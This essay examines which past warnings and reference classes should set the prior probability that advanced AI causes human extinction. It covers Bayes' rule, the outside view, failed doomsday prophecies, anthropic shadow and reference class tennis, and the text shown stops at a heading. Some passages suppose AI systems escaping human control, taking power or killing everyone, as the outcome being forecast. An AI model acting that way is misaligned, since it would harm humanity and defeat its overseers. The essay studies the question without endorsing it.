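# Doomsday Warnings and AI Risk: Which Past Warnings Should Set the Prior?

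## What is a reference class, and why does it matter for warnings about AI?

Some AI researchers, company heads and philosophers warn that advanced AI may cause human extinction this century. They fear that people will lose control of AI systems that equal or surpass humans at most intellectual work. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can check the claim against experience, and many people judge it by comparison instead. Critics liken those who give the warning to doomsday cults. Others liken them to the scientists who warned of nuclear war, or to those who warn of climate catastrophe. Each comparison comes with a record of earlier warnings, which people can use to estimate how likely the new warning is to be right before they look at the argument for it.

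The starting probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction this century depends heavily on which past cases are used for comparison. If the claim is grouped with religious prophecies of the end of the world, the probability is close to zero, because every prophecy whose date has passed has failed. If it is grouped with warnings from physicists and other scientists, the record is far shorter. The blog essay *On AI Doom* dates the first scientifically serious fears of human extinction to the invention of nuclear weapons. The claim can also be grouped with new technologies that looked threatening when they appeared. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates the risk for several such classes. Its average chance of human extinction over fifty years is 3.94% for threatening inventions and 0.00539% for dangers that scientists have tried to measure, such as asteroid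 strikes, supernovae and biological weapons. The first figure is about 730 times the second.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the present one and uses to estimate how likely an outcome is. The *base rate* is the share of those past cases in which the outcome occurred. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence specific to it.

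A base rate often serves as the prior, but the two can differ. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the base rate for inventions is zero, but Freitas-Groff arrived at nearly 4%. He began with a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, a standard way to represent near-ignorance. This has the same effect as adding half an imaginary disaster and half an imaginary non-disaster to the record. After *n* inventions and no extinction, the estimate is 0.5 / (*n* + 1), which gives 4.5% after ten inventions and 0.5% after a hundred. The estimate therefore depends on the starting assumption and on how many past inventions a person counts as threatening, which Freitas-Groff admits is subjective.

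### From prior to conclusion: Bayes' rule

A prior is only a starting point. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the step from there to a conclusion, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

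The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true after taking the evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a household at night. Fires break out on one night in 1,000, so the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 999. The alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and 1% of nights without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 95. The posterior odds are therefore 95 to 999, and the probability of a fire is about 9%. Even though the alarm is good, there is probably no fire, because fires are rare. Now someone smells smoke. If, given that the alarm has sounded, the smell is twenty times as probable with a fire as without one, the odds rise to 1,900 to 999, a probability of about 66%. The second ratio has to take the alarm into account because burnt toast can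 cause both the alarm and the smell. Treating them as independent evidence would overstate the probability of a fire.

Freitas-Groff recommends this procedure for updating a class-based prior, and the result depends heavily on the class. Evidence that is ten times as probable if the AI extinction claim is true as if it is false would raise a prior of 3.94% to about 29%, but a prior of 0.00539% to only about 0.05%. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of about 24 from the first prior and about 18,500 from the second. Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still reach very different probabilities. A prior of exactly zero is worse still, because zero times any ratio is zero, so no evidence could change it.

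### The outside view and the inside view

The usual argument for starting from a class of past cases, rather than from the case itself, draws on a story about a school textbook. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses centred on two years, and none exceeded two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He ranked the present team slightly below average. The team carried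 on anyway and finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest.

Fox himself had guessed about two years. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called these two ways of thinking the *inside view* and the *outside view*. Someone taking the inside view estimates from the details and mechanisms of the case itself, such as the number of chapters and the weeks needed for each. Someone taking the outside view estimates from the record of similar cases. The team's inside view failed partly because the first chapters were the easy ones, and partly because plans don't account for divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies. A forecaster taking the outside view doesn't have to foresee these, because the other teams' completion times already include such delays. Kahneman uses the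 base rate as an anchor, then adjusts for the particular case.

The story is weak evidence. Fox was speaking from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke". The details also differ between tellings. The later one gives a 40% chance of failure, while an earlier one, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007), gives an even chance.

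Better evidence comes from research on the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of one's own plans and to overestimate their benefits. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, reports two results from the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross. Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar essays in the past. In the other experiment, students who first visualised how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so visualising the details had made the forecast less accurate.

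Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Planners needed such a method because costs had overrun forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. From 172 completed road projects, Flyvbjerg calculated that planners who want no more than a 20% risk of an overrun should add 32% to the budget. The British government adopted the method in 2004. In its first recorded use, reviewers of a proposed Edinburgh tram line found that the project needed a budget of about £400 million for an 80% chance of avoiding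 an overrun, compared with the promoter's £320 million.

This evidence shows that people's forecasts of their own projects err in a consistent direction, and that past results can be used to measure the error. Flyvbjerg cites experiments in which outside-view information made forecasts more realistic, but the British scheme was only two years old when he wrote, too new to compare corrected budgets with final costs. The evidence also comes from events that recur often and finish soon. A planner can consult 172 roads and will learn within years whether the forecast was right. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes without precedent, and that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. But according to LessWrong, the economist Robin Hanson argues for using reference classes to forecast the far future too. Yudkowsky replies that one Christmas's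 shopping resembles the next far more closely than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture.

The people in these studies were too optimistic, and the outside view corrected this by making them expect more trouble. Sceptics of AI extinction use the outside view to make people expect less. They may be right to do so, but studies of shoppers and tram promoters don't show that people who warn of catastrophe exaggerate. Evidence for that would have to come from the record of such warnings.

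### One case, many classes

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described what is now known as the reference class problem. To give a single event a probability from frequencies, one must first put it in a class, but any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency differs between them. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen (2026) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. But she also belonged to the classes of all women and of women her age, and a doctor who didn't know about the mutation would have given her a different figure without making an arithmetic mistake.

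Reichenbach held that probabilities are frequencies, and philosophers long regarded the reference class problem as a defect of that theory. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the other theories of probability have the same problem. If a probability is a degree of belief, a person can name a number without naming a class. But if any number will do, it is unclear why anyone should act on it, and if the number has to answer to evidence about similar cases, someone still has to choose the cases. Hájek thinks that half of the problem dissolves, because an event has no single true probability, only a probability *given* one description or another. He leaves open the other half, which is how to choose the description to rely on when making a decision. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) takes the same position on medical prognosis, arguing that calling the probabilities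 degrees of belief does not settle which facts ought to determine them.

AI is both the subject of a new prophecy of the end and a new, threatening invention. On this account, the probability of extinction given the first description and the probability given the second can both be correct, even if they differ, because they are conditional on different descriptions.

The problem causes little trouble in ordinary practice. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that an estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% or so with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. An insurer also covers many drivers, so it doesn't need to be right about any one of them. Höltgen calls a set of predictions *calibrated* when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A company that gives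 each of 10,000 drivers a 5% chance of a claim expects 500 claims, and it can compare that with the actual number at the end of the year. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) makes the general point that statistical tools can shrink the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for a single case.

Human extinction from AI is a single event that will either happen or not, so the outcome can't show whether a forecast of 4% was right. The only way to check the forecast is to test the method behind it on other events, and researchers disagree about which events to use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no reference class is close enough to give a usable number, though they allow that closeness is a matter of degree. Freitas-Groff also calls superhuman AI unprecedented, but he thinks a rough anchor is better than none.

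### Extinction, existential risk and mass harm

Choosing a reference class also means choosing which outcome to count, and people often cite the record of one outcome as if it were the record of another. *Extinction* means that every human dies. *Existential risk* is the risk of extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs. *Mass harm* means the death or injury of very many people, after which the rest recover.

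The base rate depends heavily on the reference class. The essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, and for human extinction the count is zero. If the two nonzero rates held steady, the chance of at least one such event in a century would be about 87% for the smaller kind and 18% for the larger.

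Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI vary in a similar way. His averages for extinction by 2070 run from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines the classes. His averages for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control run from about 16% to 26%. He places existential risk somewhere between the two ranges. Someone can therefore accept a low figure for extinction and still think AI is more likely to take power than to kill everyone.

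Confusing mass harm with extinction can favour either side. Plagues and world wars show that mass harm happens, but they are little evidence about extinction. Someone who dismisses the extinction claim by pointing to predicted famines that never came is relying on predictions about mass harm, not extinction. Failed prophecies that everyone would die are weak evidence against a warning that AI will kill many people, since events on that scale have occurred about twice a century.

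## What does it show that every past prediction of the end has failed?

Sceptics of AI extinction often begin by noting that every prophecy that set a date for the end of the world has failed, and many count scientists' predictions as well as religious ones. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor taw (2009) grouped such scientists as "science-y Doomsday predictors", giving as examples Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted mass starvation from overpopulation, and Matt Simmons, who warned that oil production was about to peak. According to taw, no scientific prediction of doom had ever come true, and most had failed by a wide margin. The same writer later widened the class to all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or bad, and put their success rate at zero. If the AI extinction claim belongs in that class, people can dismiss it without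 studying AI.

An article on the website Human Progress (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich. It opens with Ehrlich's prediction that "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which a reader might take for Yudkowsky's. When Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, the world had three and a half billion people. It now has more than eight billion, and the famines he predicted did not happen. The article predicts that Yudkowsky will prove just as wrong and asks by what date he would admit it, which is a fair question for anyone who predicts a catastrophe. But Ehrlich was wrong about food production, and his mistake is evidence about AI only if Yudkowsky's prediction would fail for the same reason.

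### A century of technological apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor (2026), in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, offers such a reason. He leaves religion aside and traces a series of popular fears that technology was about to destroy civilisation. The early Industrial Revolution produced no such fear. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. The first of these fears arose after the First World War, when people across the West came to believe that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In a parliamentary debate on disarmament in 1932, Clement Attlee, a future British prime minister, said that civilisation would be wiped out unless governments restrained air warfare. The former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the young not to blame the old "when the next war comes, and European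 civilisation is wiped out".

The war came, and so did the bombing of cities and a new weapon more destructive than any before it, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor puts the death toll at about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to pass their pre-war populations.

After 1945, people feared particular technologies, but which ones they feared kept changing. They first feared nuclear explosions, then bombs designed to spread long-lasting fallout, then nuclear winter. They also feared overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution and global warming, and now they fear AI. According to Landau-Taylor, people give each apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive, then lose interest without settling the argument.

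He finds the same steps in each case. Thinkers first describe something that would destroy humanity if it went far enough, and they are usually right. For example, enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the Earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then describe how the disaster could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that the careful ones identify as assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the claims without that caveat. The mistake is to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

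Landau-Taylor accepts that the idea of machines replacing humanity is old and that the danger is obvious. He says today's AI warnings add a claim about timing, which he thinks is poorly supported. One of his examples is a 2020 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which assumes a "relatively unrealistic" route to powerful AI because that route is simpler to analyse.

The failure of past predictions is a good reason to distrust vivid timetables for catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that the timetable for AI is wrong. Nobody ever built a cobalt bomb, whereas several companies are trying to build superhuman AI, and their progress can be measured. Judging how close they are requires evidence about AI, which the earlier fears don't provide.

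Landau-Taylor also explains why false alarms keep occurring. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist or was far smaller than stated. He thinks stories in which technology destroys its makers attract a large audience, whatever the evidence. If he is right, popular alarm is only weak evidence of danger. For example, if the public would take alarm at 90% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and hearing an alarm raises a prior of 1% to about 1.5%. Explaining why people would believe something even if it were false removes most of the reason to trust their belief, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false. Landau-Taylor accepts something close to this. He writes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that humanity is surely closer to a technological catastrophe than it was in 1918, because the power to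 destroy has kept growing.

### How low a record of zero successes pushes the estimate

Suppose that every warning in a class has the same unknown chance *p* of being right, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that *n* warnings all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who starts with no idea of *p* might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* failures, that person weights each value of *p* by the chance that it would have produced those failures, and takes the average:

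estimate = ∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Freitas-Groff's Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior adds half of each and gives 0.5 / (*n* + 1).

| Failures with no success | Uniform prior | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% |
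| 8 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.25% |

Neither formula ever gives zero, and ten failures show very little. If one warning in four were right, ten in a row would still fail about 6% of the time. Two hundred failures are much stronger evidence, because even if only 1.5% of warnings were right, a run that long would occur only about 5% of the time.

The number of failures depends on which fears are included and how they are grouped. Landau-Taylor's series contains eight fears before AI, which gives an estimate of 10% from a uniform prior. But fallout and nuclear winter are both ways for a nuclear war to kill people, and overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and warming are all effects of industrial growth. Grouping the eight into conventional war, nuclear war and industrial growth leaves three failures and doubles the estimate to 20%. Adding fears that never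 became popular, such as self-replicating nanotechnology and accidents at particle accelerators, would lower it.

It is also unclear which of these predictions have failed. A nuclear war could still happen, so a warning about one that gave no date has not yet proved false. Other warnings may have been self-defeating, in that they prompted the action that prevented the harm and so look mistaken afterwards. *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to the sceptical argument, includes a tally by Will Petillo of four alarms that many of the relevant experts supported. He counts the fear that population would outrun food as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people averted or reduced. Petillo worked from memory, and it is doubtful that the ozone hole would have killed everyone, so his tally is no more reliable than taw's. The two tallies cover some of the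 same history but reach opposite results, because taw asks whether the predicted disaster happened and Petillo asks whether the danger was real.

Religious prophecy provides many more cases, but they are not all independent. Prophets within a tradition share scriptures and methods of calculation, and a group whose date has passed may announce another. A hypothetical record might contain 200 dated prophecies, twenty from each of ten traditions. If the twenty prophecies in each tradition must all be right or all be wrong, the record contains ten trials, and the uniform estimate is 8.3% instead of 0.50%. If they are partly dependent, statisticians can apply a standard correction, dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 200 prophecies to about nineteen independent trials and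 gives an estimate of about 4.8%.

The 8% figure comes mostly from the uniform prior, which treats a 90% success rate for prophets as being as plausible as a 1% rate, so it shouldn't be taken as the chance that the next religious prophecy will come true. Anyone who doubts that scripture reveals the date of the end has reason to start with a much lower estimate, and hardly needs the count of failed predictions. But that doubt is no reason to start with a low estimate for an argument about AI.

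### Nobody can record a correct prediction of extinction

Humanity can go extinct only once, so almost all extinction predictions would fail even in a doomed world. If 200 people in turn predicted the end and the last was right, the success rate would be 0.5%, and everyone who checked the record beforehand would have found no successes. One commenter on taw's post observed that if people predict many disasters and at most one happens, any particular prediction is very unlikely to be right. Another replied that this is little comfort, because what matters is the chance that any of them happens.

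The blog essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* takes the objection further, arguing that people can notice that a prediction of doom was wrong only if they survive. Living observers will therefore always find that every past prediction of extinction failed. The essay suggests that, for all anyone knows, the prophets of doom are reliable.

The essay relies on a model from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. To illustrate the model, suppose that 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and that intelligent life survives on one in ten of the planets where the eruption occurs. Five hundred planets have no eruption and life survives on 50 of the others, which leaves 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of those 550, or 9.1%,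 have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took that share as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, a share *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) of the survivors have the disaster in their past. An estimate of *P* based on that share is too low by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the hidden part of history the *anthropic shadow*. Nobody could find traces of an asteroid 100 kilometres wide that struck the Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look. They therefore consider the absence of such traces weak evidence about how often such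 asteroids strike.

### Does survival count as evidence?

A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* objected with a thought experiment. Suppose many people each flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each has a blue tile that may be painted red after any head. People whose tiles stay blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. Yet each of them should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because once the heads are known, the tile's colour adds no information about the bias. The author replied that people can see a tile of either colour but cannot observe their own extinction.

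Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this difference doesn't matter. He imagines Jack, the latest in a long line of generations that each faced the same chance of a fatal eruption. Jack finds no fatal eruptions in the record, and he could not have found any. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, so she would have been there to study Earth's history whatever had happened. She should infer from the long record without a fatal eruption that such eruptions are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times should infer that heads is unlikely. Jack has the same information, and Thomas argues he should draw the same conclusion.

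For disasters that life sometimes survives, Thomas finds two effects that cancel out. The first, which Ćirković and colleagues describe, is that the true rate of disasters is probably higher than the observed rate, given that life has survived. The second is that long survival is evidence of a low true rate, because life on dangerous planets seldom lasts. The observed rate in a long record is therefore about right. The example of the 1,000 planets leaves out the second effect because every planet in it has the same 50% chance of an eruption. People who don't know their own planet's chance have to consider that they may live on a safer one.

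Thomas compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who recruits ten centenarians learns almost nothing from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. A researcher who chooses ten young people at random, and later finds that all of them reached 100, learns a good deal. The participants have the same medical histories in both studies, but only the second researcher could have ended up with a group who had died young. Thomas claims only that a resemblance to the first study can't settle the matter, not that either study matches Jack's position exactly.

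*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* shows how much survival can lower an estimate of risk. The essay uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. It starts by treating it as equally likely that the world had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction and that it had a 90% chance. For people alive after the Cold War, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the safer possibility, and the probability of the more dangerous one has fallen from 50% to 1.1%.

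Thomas has the better argument. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. If so, failed extinction prophecies count against the methods behind them in the usual way. Suppose that ten people used a method that is right half the time, each making an independent prediction of extinction by a date now past. The chance of surviving all ten dates would be 1 in 1,024. If the method were worthless and nothing else threatened humanity, survival would be certain, and therefore 1,024 times as probable. The anthropic-shadow view rules out this calculation, so people have to judge extinction hazards from other evidence, such as telescope surveys of objects near the Earth in the case of asteroids.

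The two views differ much less over AI. Jack can learn from his ancestors' survival because they faced the same hazard he faces. Past generations did not live alongside machines that could overpower them, so the centuries they survived don't count as trials of that hazard. If only years with such machines count, *n* is zero or close to it, and both formulas give about 50%, which is the assumption of ignorance they started from.

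Survivorship also can't excuse failed predictions of disasters that would have left plenty of survivors. taw made this point in advance, noting that forecasters of overpopulation and oil shortage predicted famine, war and economic collapse. taw also claimed that any real chance of nuclear extinction would produce smaller nuclear wars that killed millions every couple of years. That is too strong, since a kind of war can be rare and still be enormous when it comes. Another commenter's milder version is sound. Where disasters come in all sizes, a shortage of small ones is evidence against large ones. How far this applies to AI depends on whether a system capable of killing everyone would cause smaller disasters first.

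### Coffee, moonshine and the need for a fair count

Some sceptics cite a single case instead of a record of past predictions. One popular example is that kings and queens once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless, so people should relax about AI. Even this case is a poor example, because the rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help to bring about revolutions in England and France.

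The larger problem is how the example was chosen. A person searching for a baseless fear will find one whether such fears make up a tenth of all fears or nine-tenths, so finding one is almost no evidence of how common they are (its likelihood ratio is about 1). Someone arguing the opposite could as easily list dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. To get from examples to a prior, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms outnumber justified ones, and by how much.

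People who worry about AI make the same mistake, as some of them admit. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as moonshine less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. The story shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but it doesn't make superhuman AI more probable, because experts have also been right to call things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

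In a comment on taw's post, Robin Hanson proposed that researchers collect a history of disputed topics, record the features of each, note who now appears to have been right, and test which rules of thumb the data support. To do this for warnings of catastrophe, they would have to choose cases without regard to the outcome, for instance by taking every warning that a set of newspapers printed in a given year, and decide beforehand what counts as a success. Neither taw's list nor Landau-Taylor's series meets that standard, because both authors picked their cases after the outcomes were known.

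### Confident claims, modest claims and lesser dangers

Even an imperfect count of failed predictions is strong evidence against people who confidently name a date for the end. If ten people each give a 90% chance of extinction by a certain year, and their predictions are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they each give a 5% chance, all ten will fail about 60% of the time, so a long run of failures is only weak evidence against modest forecasters. This record supports a prior well under 1% for a new claim that everyone will die by a stated year, if the claim comes from a method like those that have failed before.

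Many warnings about AI don't commit to a firm date. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, named 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, but gave median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky is confident that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but he deliberately gives no dates. Landau-Taylor complains that careful hedging protects forecasters from ever being publicly wrong. That is true of any one forecast, and it is a reason to give cautious forecasters little credit for accuracy. It also means that the failures of bolder predictors don't count against them without further argument.

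The record is even less reassuring about dangers short of extinction. taw lists pandemics, shortages, wars and political takeovers, and says that almost none caused the suffering that people predicted. But the list includes AIDS, which has killed tens of millions of people. Attlee and Baldwin were wrong that another war would wipe out civilisation, but the war they feared killed more people than any other in history. Their warnings count as failures only if the test is whether civilisation ended, and for someone who fears that AI could kill a hundred million people, which would be harm on the scale of that war, they count as successes.

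## How should a reference class be chosen?

A reference class for the AI extinction claim can consist of events (wars, extinctions, inventions), claims (predictions of doom) or claimants (the prophets, scientists and campaigners who make them). taw counted predictions and asked how many came true. Freitas-Groff counted inventions and asked how many wiped out humanity. The Human Progress article compared one claimant with another and predicted that Yudkowsky would be wrong because Ehrlich was. People often fail to address each other's arguments because they have counted different kinds of things.

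The three counts can differ widely and all be correct. Imagine a town with records going back 1,000 years. The river flooded in 20 of those years, so the base rate for the event is 2%. In 100 of those years, somebody predicted a flood, and 10 of the predictions came true, so the base rate for the claim is 10%. Engineers made 12 of the 100 predictions and were right 6 times, so the base rate for that kind of claimant is 50%. If an engineer predicts a flood this year, the best estimate is 50%, even though floods are rare and most flood warnings fail.

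The rate for claims also already takes the warning into account. Somebody gave a warning before half of the floods (10 of 20) and in about 9% of the dry years (90 of 980), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. Updating the 2% rate for events by that ratio gives 10%, the rate for claims. A person who starts from 10% and then raises it because somebody has given a warning counts the warning twice and ends up at about 38%.

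A sceptic about AI risk may point out that every prediction of extinction has failed. One opponent replies that more capable species have displaced less capable ones, and another that eminent computer scientists are among those worried. The sceptic is counting claims, while the first reply is about events and the second is about the people making the claims. The replies therefore don't show that the sceptic miscounted, nor does the sceptic's count rebut them.

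### Reference class tennis

People who agree on what to count can still choose different cases. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls the resulting argument *reference class tennis*, in which each side picks the class that supports its own answer. His example is the idea that AI will improve itself and transform the world very quickly, which taw had grouped with failed beliefs in a coming new world.

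Robin Hanson's reference class is the occasions on which growth suddenly sped up. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. From this pattern, Hanson expected the next kind of growth to double the economy every week or two. Someone who accepts this class might still get a different number, because each kind of growth was between about 57 and 270 times as fast as the one before, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives roughly three to fourteen weeks.

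To show how easy it is to make up a reference class, Yudkowsky grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, as changes in what does the designing. That class suggests that expecting the world to carry on much as before is far too cautious. He added that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one. They can compare AI to the origin of life if it improves itself suddenly in one place, to the invention of farming if the whole economy speeds up, or to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

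In reference class tennis, where each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own, nothing settles who has won. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a 2020 LessWrong post, observed that one can almost always pick a class that gives the desired result, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem before 2022.

### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky objects mainly to people who cite the outside view as a reason to stop listening to arguments. He agrees that it can be a good reason in some cases. For example, if a student who always finishes essays about a day early plans to finish the next one eight days early, the student's reasons for expecting this time to be different should hardly change the forecast.

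Yudkowsky compares using a reference class to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He argues that the method works when there are many past cases, the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces produce the outcome each time. Otherwise, he argues, people are reasoning by analogy, and experiments on homework don't justify ignoring other arguments.

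A new road passes this test when compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 completed roads. The AI claim fails it when compared with religious prophecies, which rely on revelation or scripture and so resemble one another far more than the argument about AI resembles any of them. But passing this test is not enough, because a sufficiently mixed class will admit almost anything. Hanson's class runs from animal brains to factories, so AI hardly stands out in it. That class falls short on the other conditions, because it has only four members and it is doubtful that the same forces drove them all.

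Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this in 2005 on a mailing list for futurists. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough to forecast when AI would arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, suggested using the class of events that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything before. Researchers could find out how many of these events happened, and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what the data would show when he proposed the class. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

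Hanson answered that people nearly always think their own problem is unique, even when useful records exist. He argued that the inside view is so often bad that a crude comparison is usually a big improvement, just as simple formulas often beat expert judgment. He was right that a case can be unique and still be compared with others, as students' essays can.

Evidence for his position also extends beyond homework and shopping. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, and that experts who relied on one big theory did especially badly. Participants in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments could also choose among many reference classes for each question, and the best still did well. But those questions were mostly about the next few years, and forecasters could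 learn from their scores. Nobody has shown that people choose reference classes well when forecasting human extinction.

### One name for several methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, once urged people to use the outside view more, but later proposed that they stop using the term. In hundreds of conversations, he had heard people use it for consulting reference classes, extending trends, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI progress appeared on both his lists, of outside views and of inside views.

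Kokotajlo thinks all these methods have their uses, but he objects that the experiments supporting reference classes have lent credibility to methods those experiments never tested. For example, people may say that AI doom sounds like the talk of a doomsday cult and present this as the outside view. Often they have not listed any cults or counted outcomes, and only have a sense that the idea is strange. Strange ideas may well be false more often than ordinary ones, but that claim needs its own evidence.

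Yudkowsky doubted that the proposal would help, because people would start calling their analogies "reference class forecasting". Another critic replied to Kokotajlo that speakers usually make clear which method they mean. This critic also argued that the methods all rely more on track records than on a theory of how the thing works, so Tetlock's results lend some support to all of them. That support is weaker the further a method is from what Tetlock tested. Kokotajlo's advice is worth following, if only because someone who has to say "reference class" is likely to be asked which class it is and why it is the best one.

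### Rival classes are not equally good

Some reference classes are better than others, so reference class tennis is no reason for despair. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of forecasting Tesla's share price six months ahead, where most classes are plainly bad. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but now stood at $1,800, so that record was of little use. Comparing Tesla with all shares or all car companies was no better. Manheim, who has a strong record in forecasting tournaments, preferred the range of future prices implied by the options market, where traders bet on how far a price will move. He recalls that this approach easily beat forecasters who built their own models from past prices.

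When no class is clearly best, Manheim recommends consulting several. One commenter added that the classes shouldn't all count equally, because some are less applicable, less plausible, or redundant with others. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a good causal model usually makes the choice of class matter less.

The spread between classes is also informative. If several sensible classes gave a chance of extinction between 2% and 4%, the choice among them would hardly matter. But Freitas-Groff's averages for two classes are hundreds of times apart, so a forecaster should put little confidence in either figure as a prior and rely mostly on evidence about AI itself. The spread is informative only when the classes meet some standard, because anyone can widen it by adding a silly class.

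### Four criteria

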